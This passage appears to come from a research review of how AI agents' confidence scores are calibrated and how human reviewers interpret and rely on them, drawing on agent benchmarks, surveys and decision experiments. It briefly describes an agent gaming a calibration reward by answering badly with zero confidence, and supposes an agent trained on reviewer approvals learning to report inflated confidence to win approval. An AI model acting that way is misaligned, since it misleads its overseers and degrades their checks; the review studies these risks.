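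These figures probably overstate the agent's overconfidence, because the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, for instance when the agent wrote a date in an unexpected format. Sánchez reviewed 34 answers that the grader had failed but a second automatic check had passed, and judged 30 of them correct.

The gaps are larger on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three somewhat older models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about a hundred lines across four files. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

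| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate after reading the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The ranking was poor here as well. It was slightly worse for all three models after they had seen the code, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing plausible code makes the models more confident. In one case, the estimate before the work was 45%, with a note that the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the model read the code, but the code failed.

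The models also judged work in progress. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much for tasks that would succeed as for those that would fail. Lin and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with overconfidence late in the task. In their study the acting agent judged itself, whereas here a second copy read the record. The tasks also differed, so it is hard to tell what explains the contrast. Builders can't assume that confidence will drift in a particular direction.

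Agents are not always overconfident. *MarketBench* (2026) had six models predict their success on 93 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an easier collection. All six solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro was overconfident again, while GPT-5.2 was underconfident this time. GPT-5.2 may have switched because stated confidence varies less than difficulty does. *Blind Spots* (2026) gives more direct evidence, from tasks that agents carry out by typing commands at a terminal. Every model lowered its predictions on the harder of two task sets, but by less than its success rate dropped. Overconfidence rose from 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and from 38 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. An agent's calibration record on routine claims may therefore make it look better calibrated than it is on difficult ones.

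The agent's tools also affect how confident it is when it is wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools on questions it got wrong every time. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 0.88 without tools, 0.90 when it could search and 0.95 after training to use search. On a set of mathematics problems, the ability to run code lowered its confidence from 0.97 to 0.91, and to 0.89 after training. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools return. A search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. That seems plausible, but they tested only one small model in this comparison, and 0.89 is still very high for answers that are all wrong.

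It is still unclear which kind of number to display. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared stated probabilities with shares from ten repeated samples in models that pass probabilities to each other. Sampling worked better for GPT-4.1-mini, but for GPT-5.4-nano the sampled shares were more overconfident than the stated probabilities.

Sánchez, Kaddour and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues all scored a single probability at a time, the probability that an answer, a step or a task would come out right. Their results provide little evidence about whether a reviewer can trust the 0.42 on a runner-up option.

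### Correcting the numbers

The easiest correction is to change the request. When Kaddour and colleagues told the second copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT's estimates dropped by 12 points on code that failed and 11 points on code that worked, so the request had only made it less confident overall. Fitting a simple curve to known outcomes reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01 without asking it to look for bugs. Claude's estimates dropped by 16 points on code that failed and 8 points on code that worked, which suggests that it was finding real faults, although the difference was not statistically significant.

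Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use the whole trajectory instead. Their program records the agent's token probabilities at every step and reduces them to 48 measurements, such as how confident the agent was at the start and how sharply its confidence changed between steps. A logistic regression, trained on trajectories with known results, turns these into one probability of success. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, ECE fell from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, but AUROC only rose from 0.61 to 0.64. On an exam that an agent mostly fails, a program can get a very low ECE by learning little more than the failure rate. The improvement on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is more convincing, with ECE down from 0.454 to 0.102 and AUROC up from 0.59 to 0.71. The method needs token probabilities, so it can't be used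 with several commercial models.

A third approach is to train the agent itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld to state its chance of completing the task at each step. The agent repeatedly attempted the same tasks, and the main reward for each stated probability was 1 minus its squared distance from the eventual outcome. Some versions weighted successes and failures equally. Across four versions, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

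Much of this improvement again came from the base rate, as Hathidara points out. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful episodes, and the agent's average confidence fell toward that rate, from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Ranking also improved, but less sharply. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the agent succeeded in 56% to 66% of the early steps it was most confident about, up from 49%.

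The improvement came from recognising which tasks were hard. When the agent attempted the same task several times, training did not detectably help it tell which attempts would succeed, though it helped somewhat in the first few steps of TextWorld, another text game. This is a serious limitation for a display of several options. Knowing that a claim is difficult helps the reviewer decide whether to check it, but ranking the refund above the replacement requires comparing the options within that claim.

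Training for calibration can also reduce accuracy. Xuan and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness. Under this rule, right and wrong answers both earn 0 when confidence is zero, so the agent can avoid any penalty by answering badly and reporting zero confidence. On one set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. A revised reward, which always gave right answers at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0, kept accuracy at 46% but lowered ECE only to 0.30.

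### What the option list does to the numbers

Unlike a single success probability, a distribution over actions depends on how the options are divided. Splitting the refund into a card refund and store credit, which earlier put the replacement on top, also raises the entropy from 1.44 to 1.90 bits, so the agent looks less certain even though its judgment hasn't changed. Researchers deal with this in text by grouping answers that mean the same thing. A developer can similarly add up the probabilities of equivalent actions before displaying them, but has to decide which ones the reviewer would regard as equivalent, since a customer who wants the money back may not accept store credit.

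A missing option distorts the numbers in the other direction, making the listed options look more likely than they are. Suppose a quarter of kettle claims call for a new lid, which is not on the list. The true chances of the four listed actions then add up to 0.75, but the displayed probabilities have to add up to 1. Even if the agent gets the proportions exactly right, a refund with a true chance of 0.36 will appear as 0.48. The robot planner described earlier had "an option not listed here" among its choices, so it could assign the missing probability to that option. The agent then has to estimate how often its own list is incomplete, and that estimate also needs checking against outcomes.

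The order of the list can also affect the probabilities, because language models sometimes favour a particular letter or position regardless of its content. If being listed first shifted 0.03 from the second option to the first, the kettle agent's 0.48 and 0.42 could be two equally likely options at 0.45, and swapping them would reverse the recommendation. A developer can guard against this by asking the question several times, with each option appearing in each position once, and averaging the results. With four options, that takes at least four runs. If the probabilities change between runs by more than the gap between the top two options, the reviewer shouldn't read much into which one ranked higher.

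### Confidence that training has shaped to please

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). If raters prefer answers that sound sure, the training rewards that tone whether or not the answers are right. Lin and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as finding that this kind of training can make models' reports about their own answers less reliable and more overconfident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that it also distorts token probabilities, so using those instead does not avoid the problem. The guide also claims that stated confidence has almost no relation to accuracy, which is too sweeping given how well ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra ranked its conjectures.

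Models may be more overconfident when asked for a number than when asked for words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. In 300 puzzles where the clues did not settle the answer, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in a sentence, where it could write "might", 27% when it had the option of saying "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Strengthening the internal features that drive words like "might" corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentences, but only one of 241 in the ratings. This suggests that a number on a reviewer's screen can leave out doubt that the same model would have expressed in a sentence. It does not show that training on human ratings caused the problem, because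 the study did not compare the model before and after that training.

Agents under review could have a more direct incentive to overstate their confidence. Suppose a company trains its agent on reviewers' approvals, and reviewers tend to approve when the agent reports 0.9 and check when it reports 0.6. Reporting 0.9 then earns more reward even when the agent's actual confidence is 0.6, so the agent gradually learns to use the display to get approval. A reward like Hathidara's, which depends on whether the task succeeded, avoids this problem as long as someone other than the persuaded reviewer decides what counts as success.

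## Interviews and surveys: what people take the numbers to mean

A reviewer can misuse even a perfectly calibrated number by misunderstanding what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied how people understand the confidence of AI chatbots. They interviewed eight users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151 participants.

### Four readings of "85%"

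The interviewees were Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least once a week. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects. Some mock-ups labelled the chatbot's confidence as high or low, some gave it as 85% or 30%, and some expressed it in the wording of the answer, with phrases such as "reliable sources agree".

All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One said that high confidence meant the AI had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

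These readings call for different checks. Suppose the answer makes 20 statements about the drug. If 85% is the share of statements that are right, three are wrong and the reader should look for them. If it is the chance that the whole answer is right, there may be no errors to find. If it is how closely the answer follows its source, even a perfect score leaves the answer wrong when the source is wrong. A reader who thinks the AI has already checked the answer has no reason to check it. That would be the worst misreading for an agent's reviewer, whose job is to check.

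Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although some found the percentages vague without an explanation of where they came from. Many used confidence to decide how much checking to do themselves, and they often asked for sources as well. The study had only eight interviewees, all of them young, so it can't show how common these views are.

### What users say and how they react

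Warren and colleagues surveyed American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about medical advice, and 59% said the same for everyday matters such as recipes. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information online or read the chatbot's sources. So people may say they value a confidence display but rarely use it, though they might use it more if they didn't have to ask for it.

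In the experiment, each participant studied one screenshot for at least 30 seconds. It showed a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong (the wrong starting dose was five times too high). It came with no indicator or with one of five:

- a label of high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
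- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources plus a confident or doubtful sentence

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

The indicators made little difference to trust or perceived accuracy. Before the answer was revealed, trust was highest with labels, followed by source icons, and lowest with percentages, even though most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. The gaps between percentages and the top two indicators were significant but only 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, and no other differences in trust were significant. Lower trust doesn't make percentages a bad format, since many of the answers deserved no trust. For perceived accuracy, source icons averaged 3.79 and percentages 3.66, but no two indicators differed significantly after correction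 for multiple comparisons.

Among participants who were shown either high or low confidence, Warren and colleagues found an average accuracy rating of 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. On this scale 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 meant "mostly accurate", so people rated even low-confidence answers closer to mostly accurate. The study did not detect a difference in this effect between percentages and the other formats. If participants had taken 30% as the chance that the answer was right, the ratings would probably have been much lower. They may have read it differently, or they may have ignored the indicator and judged the answer by how it sounded.

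Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 points for people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 for those who had seen low confidence. The difference may partly reflect how much each group trusted the chatbot to begin with. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err towards low confidence because a confident mistake damages trust more. If an agent did this, its reviewer would make needless checks.

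The experiment could not show whether confidence helps people decide. It assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the indicator was no help in judging correctness. Participants also had nothing to decide, and their trust ratings do not show whether they would have stopped someone from taking the wrong dose.

### A percentage of what?

People had trouble interpreting percentages long before chatbots. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2002 survey of 750 people in five cities about what that forecast means. Respondents chose from three answers: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two thirds of respondents in New York chose it, but a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where "30% of the time"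 was the most popular answer.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to a missing reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. "A 30% chance of rain tomorrow" describes a single event and names no such set, so listeners supply their own. The researchers describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

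When people explained a 30% chance of rain in their own words, several in New York and Berlin said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. That misreads a weather forecast, but a similar reading is nearly right for an agent's confidence if the developer calculates it by running the agent many times and counting its choices.

People who had spent a larger share of their lives with rain probabilities in the media were only slightly more likely to choose the right meaning (a correlation of 0.2). *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (Research in Germany, 2020) describes a later survey in which only a fifth of respondents knew what a 30% chance of rain in Berlin meant. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to learn what an agent's numbers mean just by seeing them every day.

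Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) point out in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* that people can misunderstand either the probability or the event it refers to. They gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Oregon, mostly students. On two questions about the probability itself, 65% and 90% chose the right answer. Only 39% knew that a 30% forecast referred to rain at a particular point, while 56% thought it meant rain somewhere in the area. When the forecast said that rain was "likely" instead of giving a number, 28% identified the event correctly. Removing the number would therefore not have removed the confusion, though the difference between 39% and 28% could be due to chance.

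Misunderstanding a forecast may have little effect on what people do. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) quotes the researcher Joslyn as suggesting that some people find it easier to commit to one outcome than to keep several in mind. People who think it will certainly rain for part of the day might take expensive precautions. But when Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain had to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand, the average answers were similar: 56% for those who took the percentage to refer to days, 54% for time and 51% for region. Someone who is certain of rain has good reason to take an umbrella at a much lower figure, so what people say a number means is a poor guide to how they will use it.

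### What "refund 48%" could mean

The kettle agent's display has the same gap as the weather forecast. The following interpretations are inferred from research on rain forecasts and chatbots, not from studies of reviewers.

| Reading | What "refund 48%" would mean | What the reviewer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | The agent chose a refund in 48 of 100 runs | Approve, because the refund came first |
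| Quality score | The refund scores 48 out of 100 | Reject, because 48 looks like a failing mark |
| Chance of success | A refund is right in 48 of 100 claims like this one | Compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of a check |
| Size of the refund | The customer gets back 48% of the price | Judge a partial refund that the agent never proposed |

The last reading closely resembles "rain for 30% of the time". In both cases the reader treats the outcome as certain and the percentage as how much of it will happen.

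Showing all four options would help rule out some of these readings. The numbers 48, 42, 8 and 2 add up to 100, which quality scores would do only by coincidence, and "refuse 2%" makes no sense as the size of a payment. But vote shares and chances of success both add up to 100, so reviewers would still need a label to know whether the numbers are selection probabilities or correctness probabilities.

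"Chance of success" is still too vague for a label. Success could mean that the refund follows the shop's policy, that the customer is satisfied or that the payment goes through. The percentage also depends on which claims are counted. Refunds might be right in 48% of all claims where the agent gave that number, but in 70% of those with a receipt. A clear label would state what counts as success and which claims are counted: "In past claims where the agent assigned 48% to a refund, a supervisor later judged the refund correct about 48 times in 100."

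Developers can use a label like this only if a record of past claims shows that it is true. Asking the model for its chance of being right is not enough, because its answer may measure something else, as the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests. A developer who has only repeated runs can truthfully write "the agent chose a refund in 48 of 100 runs". The reviewer learns less from this about whether to approve, but the label doesn't claim more than the developer knows.

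### Probability words

A designer could write "likely" or "unlikely" instead of percentages, but people interpret these words very differently. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. On the intelligence agencies' official scale, "likely" means 55–80%. When people weren't shown the scale, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average.

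Printing the official range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%. The overlap rose only to 39% or 40% when the range was in a linked table or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, largely because fewer than half of the participants looked at it. A review screen that hides its explanation behind an icon would probably have the same problem.

Official scales also define "likely" differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% at NATO. An American intelligence analyst would call a probability of 58% "likely", though it falls below all three ranges.

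The meaning of a word also depends on what it describes. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that the average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%. The European Commission's guidelines for drug side effects use the word for risks between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* describes an experiment in which people's risk estimates were higher and less accurate with words alone than with words and numbers together. The difference was larger for low probabilities.

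This matters for the options an agent ranks lowest. If the kettle display showed "unlikely" instead of 2% for refusal, a reviewer might assume 22%, the average estimate for that word in Wintle and colleagues' study when it appeared on its own. Refunding a claim that should have been refused costs the shop 100, so the reviewer would calculate an expected loss of 22 from that mistake alone and pay 20 for a check. The actual expected loss from that mistake is 2.

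Words can also exaggerate small differences. On the US intelligence community's probability scale, 48% is a "roughly even chance" and 42% is "unlikely", so the refund and the replacement would seem much further apart than they are.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which conclude that people differ from each other in how they use words for uncertainty but are each fairly consistent, although other studies dispute the consistency. Two reviewers could therefore treat the same claim on the same display differently, but a single reviewer might still learn how a particular agent uses these words.

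Language models give probability words such as "possible" roughly the same average meanings as people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. But agreement on average is little help to an individual reader, because people differ in what they mean by the same word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

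### Frequencies and bars

A frequency such as "48 out of 100 claims like this" is useful because it names a reference class. *Beyond Fracture Probability* concludes that people consistently find frequencies easier to understand than percentages. In the small trial described in *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, people with less education scored lower than others on exact figures when shown percentages or a chart, but not when shown frequencies. There was no such gap in how well they understood the general message.

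Part of the advantage may come from the wording, though, because a percentage can also name a reference class. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of medical decision aids, objects to "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" but accepts "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes".

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) compared ways of showing an AI's confidence. Fifty people judged whether 15 photographed skin lesions were cancerous, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Some saw no confidence level, some saw a raw or calibrated percentage, and some saw a frequency. If people disagreed with the AI, only those who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer when its confidence was higher. They were no less likely than the others to switch when the AI was wrong.

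This is weak evidence for frequencies, because each format had about a dozen people and the wording was odd. For a confidence of 72%, people were told that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. If "similar" means samples with the same confidence, the AI would call all 100 benign and be right about 72 times. The display therefore mixed up how often the AI would choose an answer with how often that answer would be right. People also saw a smaller number than in the percentage display, so the format may not explain the difference in behaviour.

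A frequency display for several options could begin "Of 100 claims with these numbers" and then list 48 refunds, 42 replacements, 8 escalations and 2 refusals. This is easy to read, but it implies that every number is accurate, which the calibration research shows developers can rarely verify.

Bars would let a reviewer see at a glance that the refund and the replacement are close. They don't solve the reference-class problem, since a reviewer could still read a bar filled to 48% as votes, quality or progress on a task. One bar divided into four parts would at least show that the options share a fixed total, which four separate bars would not. These points are design reasoning, and reviewers might react differently.

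A format that clearly changes how people see a risk may not change what they do. Ancker, Benda and colleagues reviewed research on health information in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* and found much stronger evidence that formats affect perceptions and feelings than that they affect behaviour. They also found only weak evidence about which formats patients prefer. In Andreadis and colleagues' review, most people in 10 of 12 samples preferred numbers, alone or with words, but preferring a format does not show that it leads to better decisions.

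### From chatbot users to reviewers

Trained reviewers might understand the numbers better than chatbot users do, because an employer can explain them and show how past cases turned out. But professional experience alone does not seem to be enough. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought it meant that 8 out of 100 slopes would avalanche. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts tried a prototype that displayed the uncertainty in its forecasts. Of their 44 remarks about how it communicated or explained uncertainty, five were positive. One participant asked how the uncertainty differed from the forecast.

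An employer could test whether reviewers understand the number by asking them to finish the sentence "48 out of 100...". Wrong answers would show that the label needs work. A reviewer who answers correctly could still approve the wrong refunds, and only a test with real or simulated claims would reveal that.

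## Experiments that show one confidence score

Most experiments with real decisions use a simpler display than the kettle agent's. The AI chooses between two answers, such as true and false, and people see its choice with one confidence score. That score gives the whole distribution, because 70% for one answer leaves 30% for the other. These experiments can show how well people use a probability, but not whether they can weigh several alternatives.

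To measure the score's effect, researchers have to compare people who see the AI's answer and its score with people who see only the answer. If the comparison group sees neither, the result combines the effects of the score and the answer. Several of the findings below have this limitation.

### Better trust, same accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers guessed from eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and then chose between their own answer and a model's. They gained 5 cents for a right final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of them also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

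Workers without the score switched to the model's answer about equally often regardless of its confidence. Workers with the score switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, as they should have. This was true even of workers who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. But the score made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the final answers.

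Zhang and colleagues explain that people and the model found the same cases hard. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. A low score gave workers a reason not to rely on the model, but their own answers were no better. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the model already, so there was little to gain from trusting it more.

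To give some workers an advantage, the researchers trained a second model without data on marital status and told those workers that they had information the model didn't. This did not help either, perhaps because the model was only one percentage point less accurate without marital status.

The experiment does isolate the score, but with only 36 people in each half, it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, found such an improvement in an experiment with 445 people. Participants made similar two-way choices about people's incomes, credit and school results, with either no help, a model's prediction, or the prediction and a picture of its probability. The prediction raised accuracy considerably, and adding the probability raised it slightly further, though the second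 improvement was only just significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the probability were also better at judging when their own answers were right, and they took no longer to decide.

It is hard to tell whether the probability helped people spot the model's mistakes. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw the prediction alone were more accurate than the model, as were only 7 of the 148 who also saw the probability. When an AI is better than nearly everyone, any display that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they follow it just as readily when it is wrong.

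The probabilities themselves are also somewhat doubtful. Marusich and colleagues describe them as well calibrated because a case's Brier score was below about 0.25 when the model was right and above it when the model was wrong. With two options, this is true almost by definition, since any probability above 50% for the correct option has a squared error below 0.25, whether it is 51% or 99%. The researchers also used the true answers to choose their method, and they say it is not meant for real deployment.

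In a second experiment, 600 people saw either a single probability or a range of plausible values for it, drawn as a needle or as dots. Neither difference affected accuracy. Once people have a probability, the details of how it is shown may not matter much.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

A company can also use scores to decide which cases people see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with raters who checked the facts in AI-written sentences. These raters resemble an agent's reviewers more than the income guessers do, because they judged an AI's output and could look things up.

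The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Specially trained fact-checkers had already decided whether each sentence was accurate. A second AI, the checker, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They used the most common verdict as the checker's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. This score is a selection probability, but it matched the checker's accuracy fairly well.

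The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters without help averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its score was 0.62 or lower, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time. A majority vote of the raters was right on 71.3% of them. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the checker's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences, of which about 92.4% were right, and used the raters' verdicts on these 280:

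$$\frac{1638 \times 0.924 + 280 \times 0.713}{1918} \approx 0.893$$

The combined accuracy of 89.3% means about 30 fewer errors than the checker made alone, and the raters did not need to see a score. Routing worked because the score identified cases where the checker was less reliable, and people were more reliable than the checker on those cases. In the income experiment, routing would have failed because the model did better than people even when its confidence was low.

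The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold and measured the improvement on the same sentences, so the improvement is probably a little larger than it would be on new sentences. When they later collected fresh ratings of the same sentences, that threshold gave 90.3%.

Routing leaves some errors unreviewed, and the overall accuracy doesn't show this. About 125 of the 1,638 sentences that raters never saw had wrong verdicts. For an agent that makes payments or deletes files, a few confident errors could matter more than all the others. When some mistakes are much worse than others, as in the kettle shop, routing by expected loss is safer than routing by top probability. Routing also depends on scores that rank cases well, but the scores of the programming agents described earlier separated successes from failures only slightly better than chance.

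### What helped the raters

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show people checking the hard sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. One display had only search results, and another added "evidence", the quotations the checker had selected from web pages. Others included its reasoning, its verdict or its score, and one presented two opposing arguments as a debate. The score appeared as a level and a percentage, such as "low (65%)", and the instructions described it as the chance that the checker's verdict was right.

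Evidence with search results was the only display that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the checker's verdict was right, raters with the evidence were right 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for unaided raters. They did no worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). They never saw the verdict, so it could not mislead them, and a quotation can be useful even if the checker drew the wrong conclusion from it.

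Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the checker was right, more often than any other group. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies they were right roughly 45% of the time when the checker was wrong. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce this over-reliance on the checker.

Raters who saw a verdict and a score also over-relied on the checker. When the checker was wrong, seeing both lowered the odds of a correct rating by about 30% compared with unaided raters, a significant effect (p = 0.042). Seeing only the verdict lowered the odds by somewhere between 16% and 29%, which was not significant. The two effects could be almost the same size, and the researchers did not compare the two groups directly, so the difference in significance is little evidence that the score increased over-reliance.

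The other relevant comparison instead favors showing the score. When the checker was wrong, showing raters the evidence, reasoning and verdict lowered their odds of a correct rating by 47% with the score and by 54% without it. Again, the difference is too small to support a conclusion. The experiment gives good evidence that verdicts and reasoning can mislead raters, but hardly any about whether a score makes this better or worse.

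The score also had little chance to help on these sentences, because the researchers had selected them for low confidence and every score was between 0.50 and 0.62. Raters could learn from the scores to be wary of the checker in general, but could hardly use them to decide which of its verdicts to believe. A company that sends reviewers only an agent's least confident choices would have the same problem if it displayed the confidence.

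In a later round, a majority vote of raters with evidence was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Not all of the improvement over 89.3% is due to the evidence, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again and had had more practice. The researchers ran a third round with all the groups working over the same period, and this time evidence made almost no difference:

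| What practised raters saw | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and score | 88.9% |

By then, individual raters who saw the full display with the score were right on 70.0% of the hard sentences, compared with 74.1% for raters without help (p = 0.004). The same display without the score was not significantly worse than no help. But most of the loss in combined accuracy in the table came with the reasoning and verdict, and the score accounts for at most the last 0.4 points. Agent reviewers who do the job every day will soon have more practice than any of these raters, so a display that helps in a short trial may later stop helping.

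### Too little trust and less effort

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people relied too little on an AI that was often right, unlike DeepMind's raters, who relied too much on verdicts that were often wrong. About 1,500 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers took its token probabilities for "true" and "false" and adjusted them using known answers, so that statements shown at 80% were true about 80% of the time.

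Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI alone (73.3%). On statements to which the AI gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI's answers were no better than chance. But for probabilities below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. They relied on the AI too little in these ranges, even though they knew the probability and the experimenters had told them it was calibrated.

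This could be because people distrust the AI or because they overrate their own information. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared participants' answers with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. They estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. When participants said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The radiologists discussed earlier, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight but judged their own readings fairly well. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

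People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when the AI gave it 50%. In a second stage of the experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities used outside sources less and spent about 8% less time than people who did not. On average, their own information was almost as good. The largest loss was on statements that the AI rated as very likely false, where the researchers estimate that people's own information would have led them to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

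Spending less time on near-certain cases is sensible only if the probabilities are calibrated. The GPT-5.6-sol agent described earlier was highly confident in every answer, so a reviewer who relaxed at high scores would have skipped checks on its mistakes.

About 2,000 other people took part in the second stage, which compared several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
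|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI | – | 73.3% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people | No probability for the individual statement | 74.7% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

Seeing the probability improved people's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. The experiment did not isolate the effect of showing confidence, because a probability above 50% also reveals that the AI's answer is "true", and no group saw only the answer.

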